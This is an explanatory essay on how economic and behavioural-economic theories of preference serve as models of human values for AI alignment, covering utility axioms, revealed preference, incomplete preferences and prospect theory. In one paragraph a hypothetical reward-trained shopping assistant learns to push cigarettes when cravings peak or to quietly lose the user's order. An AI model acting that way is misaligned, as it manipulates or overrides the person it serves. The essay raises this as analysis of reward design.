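# Economic and behavioural-economic accounts of preference as models of human values for AI

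## What is a preference, and why do AI researchers need a definition?

In economics, a preference is a comparison between options. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher. Economists use such rankings to explain what people buy, predict how they will respond when a price changes, and often judge whether a policy has made them better off. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the idea because they want AI systems to act on human values. They usually use preferences as a proxy for those values, since people's choices and answers give evidence of their preferences that a program can turn into numbers.

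How well the substitution works depends on what a preference is, which is hard to say even in ordinary cases. Suppose a person buys a packet of cigarettes every day but wishes to quit, and an AI assistant is about to place their weekly shopping order. Their purchase history is a reason to add the cigarettes, but what they said last week about quitting is a reason not to. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, estimated from a national household survey that 67.7% of the 28.8 million adults who smoked in the United States in 2022 wanted to quit. About half (53.3%) had tried in the past year, and 8.8% had recently succeeded. The answers were self-reported, and some people may have said they wanted to quit because it is the respectable answer, so even a stated wish to quit is uncertain evidence of a preference.

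### Four things the word can mean

A question about what the smoker prefers could be about a disposition to choose, a feeling of liking, an all-things-considered judgement, or a ranking that a theorist has written down. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the philosopher of economics Hausman (2012) describes the first three, under slightly different names, as separate concepts that people conflate in ordinary English.

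Hausman illustrates the disposition to choose with a waiter who offers Jill soup or salad and only needs to know which to bring. In this sense, Jill prefers the soup if she chooses it knowing that she could have either. By the same test, the smoker prefers cigarettes. Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, shows why the condition about knowledge matters by imagining two diners who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony would rather go to Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed that evening. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences, so inferring a preference from a choice requires an assumption about what the chooser believed. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes believing that no treatment for nicotine addiction works is in the same position as Tony.

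Liking something means enjoying it. Hausman's examples are a dog that prefers ground beef to dry food and a mother who prefers yellow roses to red ones. The receipts would look the same whether the smoker enjoys every cigarette or enjoys few of them and smokes mainly to stop the craving.

Judging one option to be better is more demanding than expecting to enjoy it more. A politician who prefers one policy to another is saying which one she thinks is better, whatever she would enjoy. Such a judgement can be partial. Hausman imagines Margaret Thatcher objecting to public health care on ideological grounds while seeing the political advantage in strengthening the National Health Service. To reach a total judgement, she has to weigh these partial judgements against each other. Hausman holds that economists usually mean total judgements when they speak of preferences, and that they should.

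This account seems to imply that the smoker prefers to quit, but Hausman adds that total rankings determine choices unless the person makes a mistake in carrying them out. The daily purchase can therefore be described in two ways. The smoker may count the craving as relevant and rank cigarettes above quitting once everything relevant is considered, or may rank quitting higher and buy cigarettes by mistake every day. An assistant that adopted the first description would order the cigarettes, while one that adopted the second would have a reason not to.

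An economist can write down a ranking of options that reproduces a person's observed purchases, and use it to predict later ones, without claiming anything about what goes on in the person's head. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues against Hausman that preferences in economics do not need an explicit definition of the kind Hausman looks for. Guala, who takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on belief, compares the term with "force" in physics or "fitness" in biology, because quite different mechanisms can underlie a preference. This is why economists can ascribe preferences to a committee as well as to a person. Such a ranking appeals to AI designers because software can store it easily. But a ranking with cigarettes at the top only summarises what the smoker bought, and it can be fitted without deciding whether the smoker is addicted, mistaken or content.

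(Hausman's own list has a further sense, favouring, as when a university gives some applicants preference over others. It has little bearing on the smoker.)

### Preferences, values and welfare

A value, as used here, is something a person cares about and can give as a reason, such as health, honesty or being around for one's children. Preferences compare options, and values supply reasons for the comparison. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes preferences as things people build out of their reasons and values. Inferring values from preferences is much harder. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships. The choices look identical whether the person is driven by ambition or by pressure from family and peers, and a ranking of options doesn't record the reason.

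This objection is partly that a ranking carries too little information. A defender of preferences could answer it by describing the options more finely, so that "a career pursued under pressure" and "a career pursued from ambition" become separate entries. Edelman and colleagues reply that the list of possible situations then grows impractically large. Another problem, which seems at least as serious, is that someone has to decide which distinctions deserve an entry, and that decision already draws on a view about what people value.

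Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three views of it. On the first, welfare consists of material conditions such as food, shelter and health care. On the second, a person has more welfare the more of their preferences are satisfied. On the third, welfare is a state of mind such as happiness. Only the second defines welfare in terms of preferences, and even its supporters seldom accept people's actual preferences unchanged, because people can be misinformed or want things that defeat their own purposes. Supporters usually either filter out some preferences or use the ones the person would have after calm, fully informed deliberation, free of mistakes in reasoning. The encyclopedia notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out what those would be.

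Satisfying a preference may also do nothing for a person's welfare. Someone can want a rainforest to survive on a continent they will never visit, and may not benefit if it does. An assistant that satisfies preferences therefore differs from one that promotes welfare or one that respects values. All three would behave alike when helping someone choose between tea and coffee, but they would treat the smoker differently.

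### Stated and revealed preferences

Preferences can also be distinguished by the evidence for them. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses, while a stated preference is one that the person reports in words, ratings or instructions. A smoker who buys cigarettes but says he wants to quit has a revealed preference for smoking and a stated preference for quitting.

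Choices and statements are both imperfect evidence of what people value. Choices are also affected by other things, and Edelman and colleagues list impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction among those that revealed preferences bundle together with values. Statements can leave out things that people care about. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover on a ticket that may not be refundable. The traveller did mind about layovers but had not thought to mention it. But some preferences can only be learned from statements, because people never get to make the relevant choice. For example, most people would prefer to win a lottery, but nobody can choose whether they do.

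Ellis and Huang also compared the two kinds of evidence. Their 267 subjects each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Afterwards they chose from 13 new pairs. An agent given only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an agent given only the written instructions. Two past choices were enough for an agent to predict as well as it could from the instructions. The subjects' writing appears to have been the weak point, because when the researchers had an AI write the instructions instead, agents that followed them did about as well as agents given the choice data.

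The gap of three points is small, and about a quarter of the subjects went against the average by conveying their preferences better in words. Ellis and Huang also asked people which agent should act for them, and people picked the better one at a rate indistinguishable from chance. A more important caution is that the study measured success against each subject's own later choices. That seems fair enough for lotteries over modest sums, but by the same standard an assistant would be correct each time it predicted that the smoker would buy another packet.

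### How preference lost its connection with pleasure

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who set out utilitarianism in the late eighteenth century, understood utility as pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Economists later found that they could do without the pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto in 1906 and John Hicks in 1939 kept only the ranking, so that a utility number showed which options ranked above others but not how good they felt. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to start from purchases alone, with the one restriction that a consumer who picks one batch of goods over another does not at the same time pick the second over the first. Guala notes that scholars now dispute how far Samuelson meant to remove mental states from economics. Taken strictly, though, his approach gives the smoker's wish to quit no weight until it changes a purchase.

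From the 1970s, psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, ran experiments in which people chose differently when the experimenter described the same options in another way. Guala reads this work as challenging the properties that economists had assumed a preference ranking to have, but not the idea that a preference is a disposition. The challenge matters a great deal for AI because a method that infers a ranking from choices needs those properties, or some substitute for them, as a starting point.

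### Why a machine needs a target it can compute

Value alignment is the project of getting AI systems to act in accordance with what people value. Much of modern AI works by optimisation, in which a program produces an action or an answer, receives a score for it, and adjusts to score higher next time, over a very large number of rounds. The score comes from a reward function, which assigns a number to states of the world and to actions. An instruction such as "Do what is good for this customer" cannot serve as a reward function because it does not specify how to calculate that number. The function has to return a number for whatever the system tries, including things its designers never imagined, and usually no person is available to ask.

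Suppose the smoker's assistant learns in this way. If it earns a point whenever the person buys something it suggested, it may well learn to suggest cigarettes when the craving is worst. If it earns a point for each day without a cigarette, it may learn to lose the order for cigarettes. Both rules are computable, but each assumes an answer to what the smoker wants, and a designer could write either one without noticing that assumption.

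Preferences give AI developers a way to turn people's judgements or behaviour into a score. A developer can show someone two answers from a language model, ask which is better, repeat this thousands of times, and fit a function that gives higher scores to the answers people picked. Training a model to score well on that function is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the wider outlook "preferentist", and they point out that it combines the claim that people's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences with the claim that an aligned AI system should maximise it too. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

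The outlook is widespread, and researchers seldom argue for it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% based values on principles. These figures probably overstate the pattern for the whole field, because the sample came from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. Annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. The pattern still matters, because the standard training methods came from this research.

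A developer can also describe the target in prose. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the company Anthropic uses to guide the training of its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith (2026) ask the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, unspoken standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. They accept a user's reliance on the model where the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". This description covers more than a purchase record does, and it separates considerations that a single ranking would merge. Those considerations still conflict in the smoker's case. The immediate desire and the right to run one's own life favour placing the order, while wellbeing and perhaps the final goal count against it. The document leaves the model to judge how to weigh them.

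AI safety researchers disagree about what human values are. Turchin and Denkenberger (2019), in *Literature Review*, surveyed what 22 of them had written on the subject and found theories that contradict one another. Some place values inside the brain, where a good enough method could extract them. Others hold that values appear only in behaviour, such as choosing or approving, so the method of measurement partly determines what there is to measure. A designer who picks an account of preference takes a side in this dispute, knowingly or not. We therefore need to ask how much each account gives the designer to build with, and which decisions about the smoker it leaves to someone else.

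## How does standard utility theory define preferences, and what does it leave out?

Standard utility theory turns a ranking of options into numbers. This conversion depends only on whether the ranking has four properties, which economists call axioms, so a designer does not need to know why a person ranks the options as they do. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose ranking has all four properties chooses as if maximising a numerical quantity. That result is much of why AI researchers feel justified in writing a person's preferences as a function.

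### The four axioms

The options in the theory include lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on chance, with known probabilities. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B for this person". If B ≽ A holds as well, the person is indifferent between the two, and if it does not, the person strictly prefers A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the axioms in roughly this form:

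- Completeness: for any two options, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise, whatever C is.

Completeness is easy to accept when the options are investment portfolios, but harder when someone has to compare, in the encyclopedia's example, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

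Indifference poses a problem even for transitivity, which looks safer. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Someone who takes coffee black can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble involving it. Many people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, accepting a very small chance of death, even though they feel they would never risk their life for $10. Independence means that the parts two lotteries have in common should not affect which is better. Most people find this reasonable in the abstract, but many violate it in practice, most famously in a pair of choices called the Allais paradox.

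### From a ranking to a number

A ranking of guaranteed outcomes gives only their order. If someone prefers a beach holiday to a mountain holiday, and either to staying at home, we could assign the three options utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 2 and 1. Averages of such numbers are therefore meaningless. For example, a lottery with an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of a lottery with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. If we relabel the 5 as a 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the second lottery now wins with an average of 5.

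To measure how far apart options are as well as how a person ranks them, von Neumann and Morgenstern looked at the risks the person would accept. Suppose someone finds the mountain holiday exactly as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of the beach and a 40% chance of staying home. Set the utility of home at 0 and of the beach at 1. The mountain then has a utility of 0.6, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If the person had required a 95% chance of the beach, the mountain's utility would have been 0.95, nearly as high as the beach's.

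The axioms extend this measurement to every lottery. Continuity guarantees that some lottery between the beach and home matches any option ranked between them. Suppose a travel firm offers a coin toss between the mountain and home. By independence, we can replace the mountain with its matching lottery, a 60% chance of the beach and otherwise home, and the offer stays as good. The person now has a 30% chance of the beach and otherwise stays home. This step also assumes that people care only about the overall probabilities, not about how many draws produce them. Every lottery over these holidays reduces in the same way to a single chance of the beach, and a larger chance is better. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, which for the coin toss is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3.

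Under the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its scale. If home scores 20 and the beach 70, the mountain has to score 50, because 50 is 60% of the way from 20 to 70. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding any constant gives a function that fits equally well, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

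A utility of 0 for staying home does not mean that the person would be miserable there. Utilities also can't be compared between people. Two travellers could both have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1, even though one would love the beach and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. A program that averages their utilities therefore assumes something about how the two scales compare, and the theorem gives no basis for that assumption.

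The traveller also does not have to calculate anything or have a feeling that the number 0.6 measures. Economists therefore say that people choose "as if" they were maximising utility. On this reading, saying that someone chose the beach because it had more utility does not explain the choice, since the larger number only records that they ranked the beach higher.

### Reading the ranking off purchases

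The theorem starts with a ranking, which has to be obtained separately. In Samuelson's approach, the ranking comes from purchases, and his rule against reversing a choice applies only to baskets of goods that the shopper could have afforded at the time.

Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2 in the first week, and a shopper buys two apples and four oranges for $10. In the second week the prices swap, and the shopper buys four apples and two oranges, again for $10. In each week, the shopper could have bought the other week's basket for only $8 but turned it down. No utility function that always increases with more fruit could produce both purchases.

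Purchases can also be inconsistent across a longer chain even when no two of them conflict. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases could have come from a consumer maximising a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it contains no revealed-preference cycle with a strict preference in it (as stated in Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). An analyst can therefore check a finite list of receipts for consistency without guessing a formula for the utility function.

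However, passing the test is weak evidence about a person's goals. The smoker who buys the same packet at the same price every day will pass, and so would someone who had quit and bought none. Failing it may not mean much either, because an analyst can often remove an inconsistency by describing the options more finely. For example, the shopper may have bought the oranges in the first week for a guest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that if any redescription is allowed, no behaviour could count against the theory.

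### What else goes into a choice

Hausman's main objection to inferring preferences from choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. Tony went to Pizza Bella Napoli because he believed that Pizza Vesuvio was closed. But the statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that choices can reveal beliefs and preferences together. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. If a person's preferences over a rich enough set of such bets satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a single probability function for the person's beliefs and a utility function that is unique except for its scale. However, the set has to include acts that nobody could perform, such as one that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Purchase records don't include choices among such acts, so in practice the analyst has to assume what people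 believed.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of Hausman's objection. A revealed preference theorist needs what Thoma calls a "limited mentalism", but only to describe the options a person chooses between. Preference itself can remain a pattern in behaviour. An economist could then describe Tony as choosing between Pizza Bella Napoli and a Pizza Vesuvio that he believes is closed. That seems adequate for predicting where he will eat tonight. An assistant booking a table for next week would also need to know that he would rather go to Pizza Vesuvio when it is open.

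The economist Amartya Sen raised another difficulty, which is that a choice can depend on which other options are available. Erna, a guest at dinner, can take the last apple in the fruit basket or have no dessert. She politely takes nothing. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her behaviour breaks a standard consistency condition, under which adding an option that she doesn't choose should not change her choice between the other two. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone visiting a friend stays for tea when the alternative is to go home, but leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the friend from the new option.

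Neither person seems irrational. An analyst could restore consistency by listing "the last apple" and "an apple" as different options, but would have to know something about table manners to think of doing so. A program that checked only for inconsistency would flag Erna's choices but could not determine whether she was being careless or considerate.

Sen also argued that people act out of commitment, doing something because they think it right and not because it makes their own lives better. Suppose the smoker buys no cigarettes for a week because a colleague is trying to quit. From the receipts, we would infer a weaker taste for smoking, though the smoker wanted a cigarette as much as ever. We could say, as Hausman would, that the smoker's total ranking takes the colleague into account. But satisfying that preference, like satisfying the wish to save a distant rainforest, may not improve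 the smoker's own welfare.

### Money pumps, and how to avoid them

So far the axioms look like a somewhat inaccurate simplification. But many theorists have claimed that a rational person has to satisfy them. The best-known argument for this is the money pump, in which someone with inconsistent preferences accepts a series of trades, loses money and gains nothing in return.

A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay 10 cents for each improvement. She brings A to a dealer, who offers her C for A and 10 cents, then B for C and 10 cents, then A for B and 10 cents. If she accepts each offer, she ends up with A again and 30 cents less, and the dealer could repeat the trades. The entry on preferences points out that this argument relies on two assumptions. The collector must be able to trade stamps for money, and at every stage, whatever has already happened, there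 must be some sum she would pay for the next swap. A collector who remembered the last round might well stop paying. Even so, it is hard to see what she gains from ranking the stamps in a circle, and most economists treat transitivity, which rules out such rankings, as part of being rational.

Completeness is harder to defend, and it matters more for human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say which is better. That is different from thinking the two equally good, because then an extra $100 for staying would settle the matter, and it probably wouldn't. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

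The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has argued that a money pump works here too, and then uses completeness to derive the other axioms. Roughly, suppose the would-be emigrant starts with the option of staying, and someone offers to swap it for emigrating. The person has no preference between the two, so nothing rules out accepting. Someone then offers to swap back for $100. Staying with $100 less is still neither better nor worse than emigrating, so nothing rules out accepting that either. A person who accepts both offers has paid $100 to end up where they started.

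Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves by refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. For example, someone who has given up the chance to stay at no cost would refuse to stay at a cost of $100. Sami Petersen turned this idea into a formal rule and argued that anyone who follows it is safe from money pumps. The dispute is about whether past options should count. Gustafsson relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, roughly that what is rational now depends only on the choices still ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the replies strongly challenge this principle, which seems right, since people notice a swindle by looking back at what they have given up.

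The rule makes a person's choices harder to interpret. The would-be emigrant refuses to stay at a cost of $100, and a program given only this refusal would wrongly infer that they prefer to emigrate.

Most decision theorists accept a weaker requirement than completeness, which is that a person could fill in the gaps in their preferences without breaking the other axioms. We can then represent someone's preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one. Suppose our traveller is unsure how good the mountain is, and the mountain's utility ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 across the set. A lottery with an 80% chance of the beach beats the mountain on every function, so the traveller prefers the lottery. A lottery with a 60% or 65% chance beats the mountain on some functions and loses on others, so the traveller has no preference between either lottery and the mountain, even though the 65% chance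 is better than the 60% chance.

A designer who uses a set of utility functions also needs a rule for choosing when the functions disagree. One rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility across the functions is highest, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls arguably much too cautious. An assistant could also ask the person, but asking will not help if they have no preference to report. An assistant that uses a single function supplies the missing preference without asking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that steer people who have not yet formed a preference towards particular careers because the designers gave those careers a higher score.

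### How often people have no preference

If preferences are just choices, completeness is true automatically, since a person who has to choose will choose something. To find incomplete preferences, experimenters therefore need either a pattern of choices that no complete ranking would produce or a way for people to decline to rank the options.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, looked for such a pattern in choices between risky prospects and ambiguous ones, whose probabilities people do not know. About half of their participants chose in a way that conflicted with models combining completeness and a weakened form of independence. Either assumption could be at fault, so a second experiment separated them. Of the participants whose choices conflicted with the models, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, a third behaved as if they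 liked to randomise between the prospects, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Further experiments ruled out mistakes and fear of regret, among other explanations. Incompleteness therefore seems to be the best explanation for perhaps a quarter of all participants, well below the half whose choices conflicted with the models.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, instead let people skip questions. More than 1,300 subjects compared small bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One bet paid $2 if it was and $14 if it was not. The researchers estimated each subject's preferences from their answers, then paid them according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they never saw. Skipped questions did not enter the estimate, so subjects who did not know which bet they preferred had no reason to guess.

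In the main sample, 39% of subjects said at least once that they could not rank a pair, though this happened in only about 3% of all comparisons. Uncertainty about how often the word is a verb does not appear to be the main cause. Among subjects who were certain of their estimate, 36% still reported such a gap, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. When the researchers told people the exact probability, just as many reported gaps. The subjects seem to have been unsure how much risk they wanted to take.

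The same subjects also made the comparisons without the option to skip. Their choices then violated transitivity far more often, and gaps and ties in their preferences explained about a third of the violations. About 95% of subjects reversed at least one strict preference between the two versions. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as indirect evidence of incomplete preferences, although they allow that some could be due to error or changing tastes. The reversals clustered on the questions that other subjects had skipped most often, which supports the incompleteness interpretation.

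*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports a similar result for people who could put off choosing. Most of those who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating rather than by choosing inconsistently. For most of them, transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than a full ranking did.

These results do not refute the standard theory. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments like theirs. But bets of a few dollars are among the easiest things to compare. When the researchers made the options more complex and ambiguous, the share of subjects reporting a gap rose from 39% to 76%. Comparisons between careers, or between freedom and security, are surely even harder.

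### The preference as a black box

A complete and transitive ranking could still be a poor account of what someone values. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues that the inconsistency of human choices, usually the first objection critics raise, is far from the most serious problem. Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, treats a preference in the standard theory as a function that takes in the state of the person and the world and returns a decision. Economists have done well by ignoring the process between the inputs and the decision, but Sotala objects that much of what we mean by a value is in that process.

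Internal conflict is an obvious case. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. Sotala also cites an experiment in which children point to either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats and get two. An observer who took their choices at face value would conclude that they preferred fewer treats. Sotala presumes that the children would not have liked this description, although the experimenters did not report how they felt.

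A defender could plausibly reply that the children had an ordinary preference for more treats and failed to act on it. But then the preference is no longer whatever their choices reveal, and the observer needs a theory of why people fail to act on their preferences. The same problem arises with the smoker, and in that case we also haven't been told which option the smoker prefers.

Sotala also objects that a utility function ignores inner experience. Wanting something and liking it depend on different processes in the brain, and Sotala suggests that behaviour we both want and like should count for more than behaviour we only want. A preference relation cannot represent this distinction unless the descriptions of the options include it.

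Change over time is a further problem. Sotala's earlier blog post, *Desiderata for a model of human values*, calls a utility function "implicitly static". A function defined over whole lives could allow for changing tastes, for example by ranking a life in which the smoker quits and stops missing cigarettes. But it would not show how the smoker's tastes are likely to develop, or whether the smoker would later regret what an assistant did for them today. Sotala wants a model of values to predict both.

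The last complaint concerns new situations, which Sotala illustrates with American property law. The law traditionally held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Once there were aeroplanes, this rule would have made every flight across the country a trespass on thousands of properties. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, with Justice William Douglas writing that "common sense revolts at the idea" of so many lawsuits. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because it did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. Seeing this requires knowing why people cared about owning land. Someone who knew only that landowners preferred owning the sky to not owning it would wrongly conclude that the old rule should stay.

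The case is about a legal rule and many people's interests, so it doesn't directly test one person's utility function, but its details support Sotala's point. A chicken farmer sued because military planes flying low overhead had hurt his business, and the Court held that the flights had in effect taken some of his property. It drew the line where flying began to interfere with using the land, which makes sense only in light of the reasons for owning land.

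Some decision theorists have tried to meet this objection within the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that expected utility theory cannot describe the reasons behind a preference, and cites work by Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which preferences depend on the properties a person sees in each option. If we know that landowners care about quiet and the use of their fields, we can work out how they would rank a plane flying over at 10,000 metres, even if nobody has ranked it before. This partly explains why people prefer what they do, but a list of past choices will seldom determine which properties matter to them.

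### What economists wanted the theory for

Economists have a good answer to many of these criticisms, which is that they never meant to describe minds. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for what they called "mindless economics", wrote that "standard economics does not address mental processes". If so, a discovery about the brain cannot refute it. Econlib (2006) is otherwise critical of them but accepts this point, comparing such a refutation to using a study of cats to disprove a theorem about prime numbers. It objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics separate from psychology by definition.

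Thoma's more modest defence is that economists often have good reasons to leave the causes of choice unspecified, depending on what they are trying to do. Someone forecasting how a tobacco tax will affect sales can use the relation between prices and purchases without settling whether people smoke from addiction or for pleasure. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2020) responds to the objection that revealed preferences cannot explain choices because they merely restate them. Vredenburgh argues that an explanation can work without identifying a cause, by bringing many different choices under one pattern, which a utility function does rather well.

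Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that revealed preference theory has survived so much criticism. *How mindless is standard economics really?* disputes Gul and Pesendorfer's description of their own field, arguing that standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal and that economists already use evidence other than choices.

The argument from purpose seems to be a sound defence of economic forecasting, but it gives little help to an AI designer, who wants to use the utility function to decide what a machine should bring about. A forecaster can correctly predict that the smoker will buy a packet tomorrow without judging whether that is good. An assistant that places the order cannot avoid that question so easily. Economists face it too, because they also use preferences to judge whether a policy has made people better off.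 That judgement depends heavily on whether a purchase reflects what someone values or a mistake they would like to stop making.

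## How does behavioural economics describe preferences instead?

Behavioural economics uses experiments and ideas from psychology to study how people choose, particularly where their choices conflict with the standard theory. Its researchers have found many cases that no utility function fits, and have proposed formulas that fit them better. They agree much more about which cases occur than about how to interpret them. The smoker's daily purchase could be an error, the result of an unusual preference, or a preference formed at the shop counter, and researchers looking at similar data have defended each of these interpretations.

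### Choices that fit no utility function

The French economist Maurice Allais described the most famous case in 1953. In a version that uses dollars instead of his francs, a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same person then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

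If winning nothing has a utility of 0, taking the certain million implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), once we subtract the 89% chance of $1 million that both options contain. Preferring the chance of $5 million in the second choice implies the reverse. No utility numbers satisfy both inequalities, so the two choices together break the independence axiom.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, found the same pattern among 156 money managers. The managers could take a certain $25,000 or bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The bet paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. Most managers (68%) chose the certain sum. A second problem was identical except that neither option paid anything if the index rose by less than 30 points, and 77% chose the option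 that could pay $75,000. Choosing the certain sum in the first problem and the $75,000 bet in the second violates independence, and 53% of the managers did so. Professional experience with money evidently doesn't prevent the violation.

The wording of a choice can also change what people prefer. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of the students. A separate group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this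 group, 22% chose the certain programme.

Psychologists call such a difference in presentation a frame. Describing the options in more detail, as with Erna's apple, would make these choices consistent only if people cared about the word "saved" as well as the lives. Different students answered the two versions, so the result shows that the wording affected the group's choices, but it doesn't show how many individuals would have contradicted themselves.

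People also rank options differently depending on whether they choose between them or price them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets of similar average value. In a typical pair, one bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the other has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but name a higher price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 73% of the 173 subjects priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet.

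In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding as it applied to economics. They suspected, among other things, that the earlier subjects had too little reason to think carefully, so they paid some of their own subjects according to their answers. When these subjects chose the safer bet, they priced the long shot higher 70% of the time, compared with 56% for subjects paid a flat amount. Reversals in the other direction were much rarer, at 13% and 11% respectively.

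If people's prices express their preferences, these subjects have circular rankings, like the stamp collector. But in 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that only about a tenth of reversals involved circular preferences, and that most came from people overpricing the long shot. A question about dollars seems to draw attention to the $16 prize. How a question is asked therefore affects the ranking, which also matters for AI developers who collect ratings or comparisons from people.

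### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed an alternative to expected utility in *Prospect Theory* in 1979 and revised it in a 1992 paper. Like expected utility, the theory multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight and adds up the results. But value depends on gains and losses from a reference point, often what the person already has, rather than on final wealth. This property is called reference dependence. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate small chances and shrink moderate and large ones.

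To estimate the numbers, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and certain sums over three sessions, for a flat fee of $25. The median estimates give these formulas for a bet with one possible gain and one possible loss:

- Value of gaining x dollars: x^0.88
- Value of losing x dollars: −2.25 × x^0.88
- Weight of a gain with probability p: p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)
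- Weight of a loss with probability p: the same formula with 0.69 in place of 0.61

The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar count a little less than the one before. The loss-aversion factor of 2.25 makes losing a sum count 2.25 times as much as winning it. A 1% chance of winning gets a weight of about 5.5%, and a 99% chance gets about 91%. When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each is the weight on the chance of doing at least that well minus the weight on the chance of doing better. Without this rule, the theory could predict that people would choose an option plainly worse than another.

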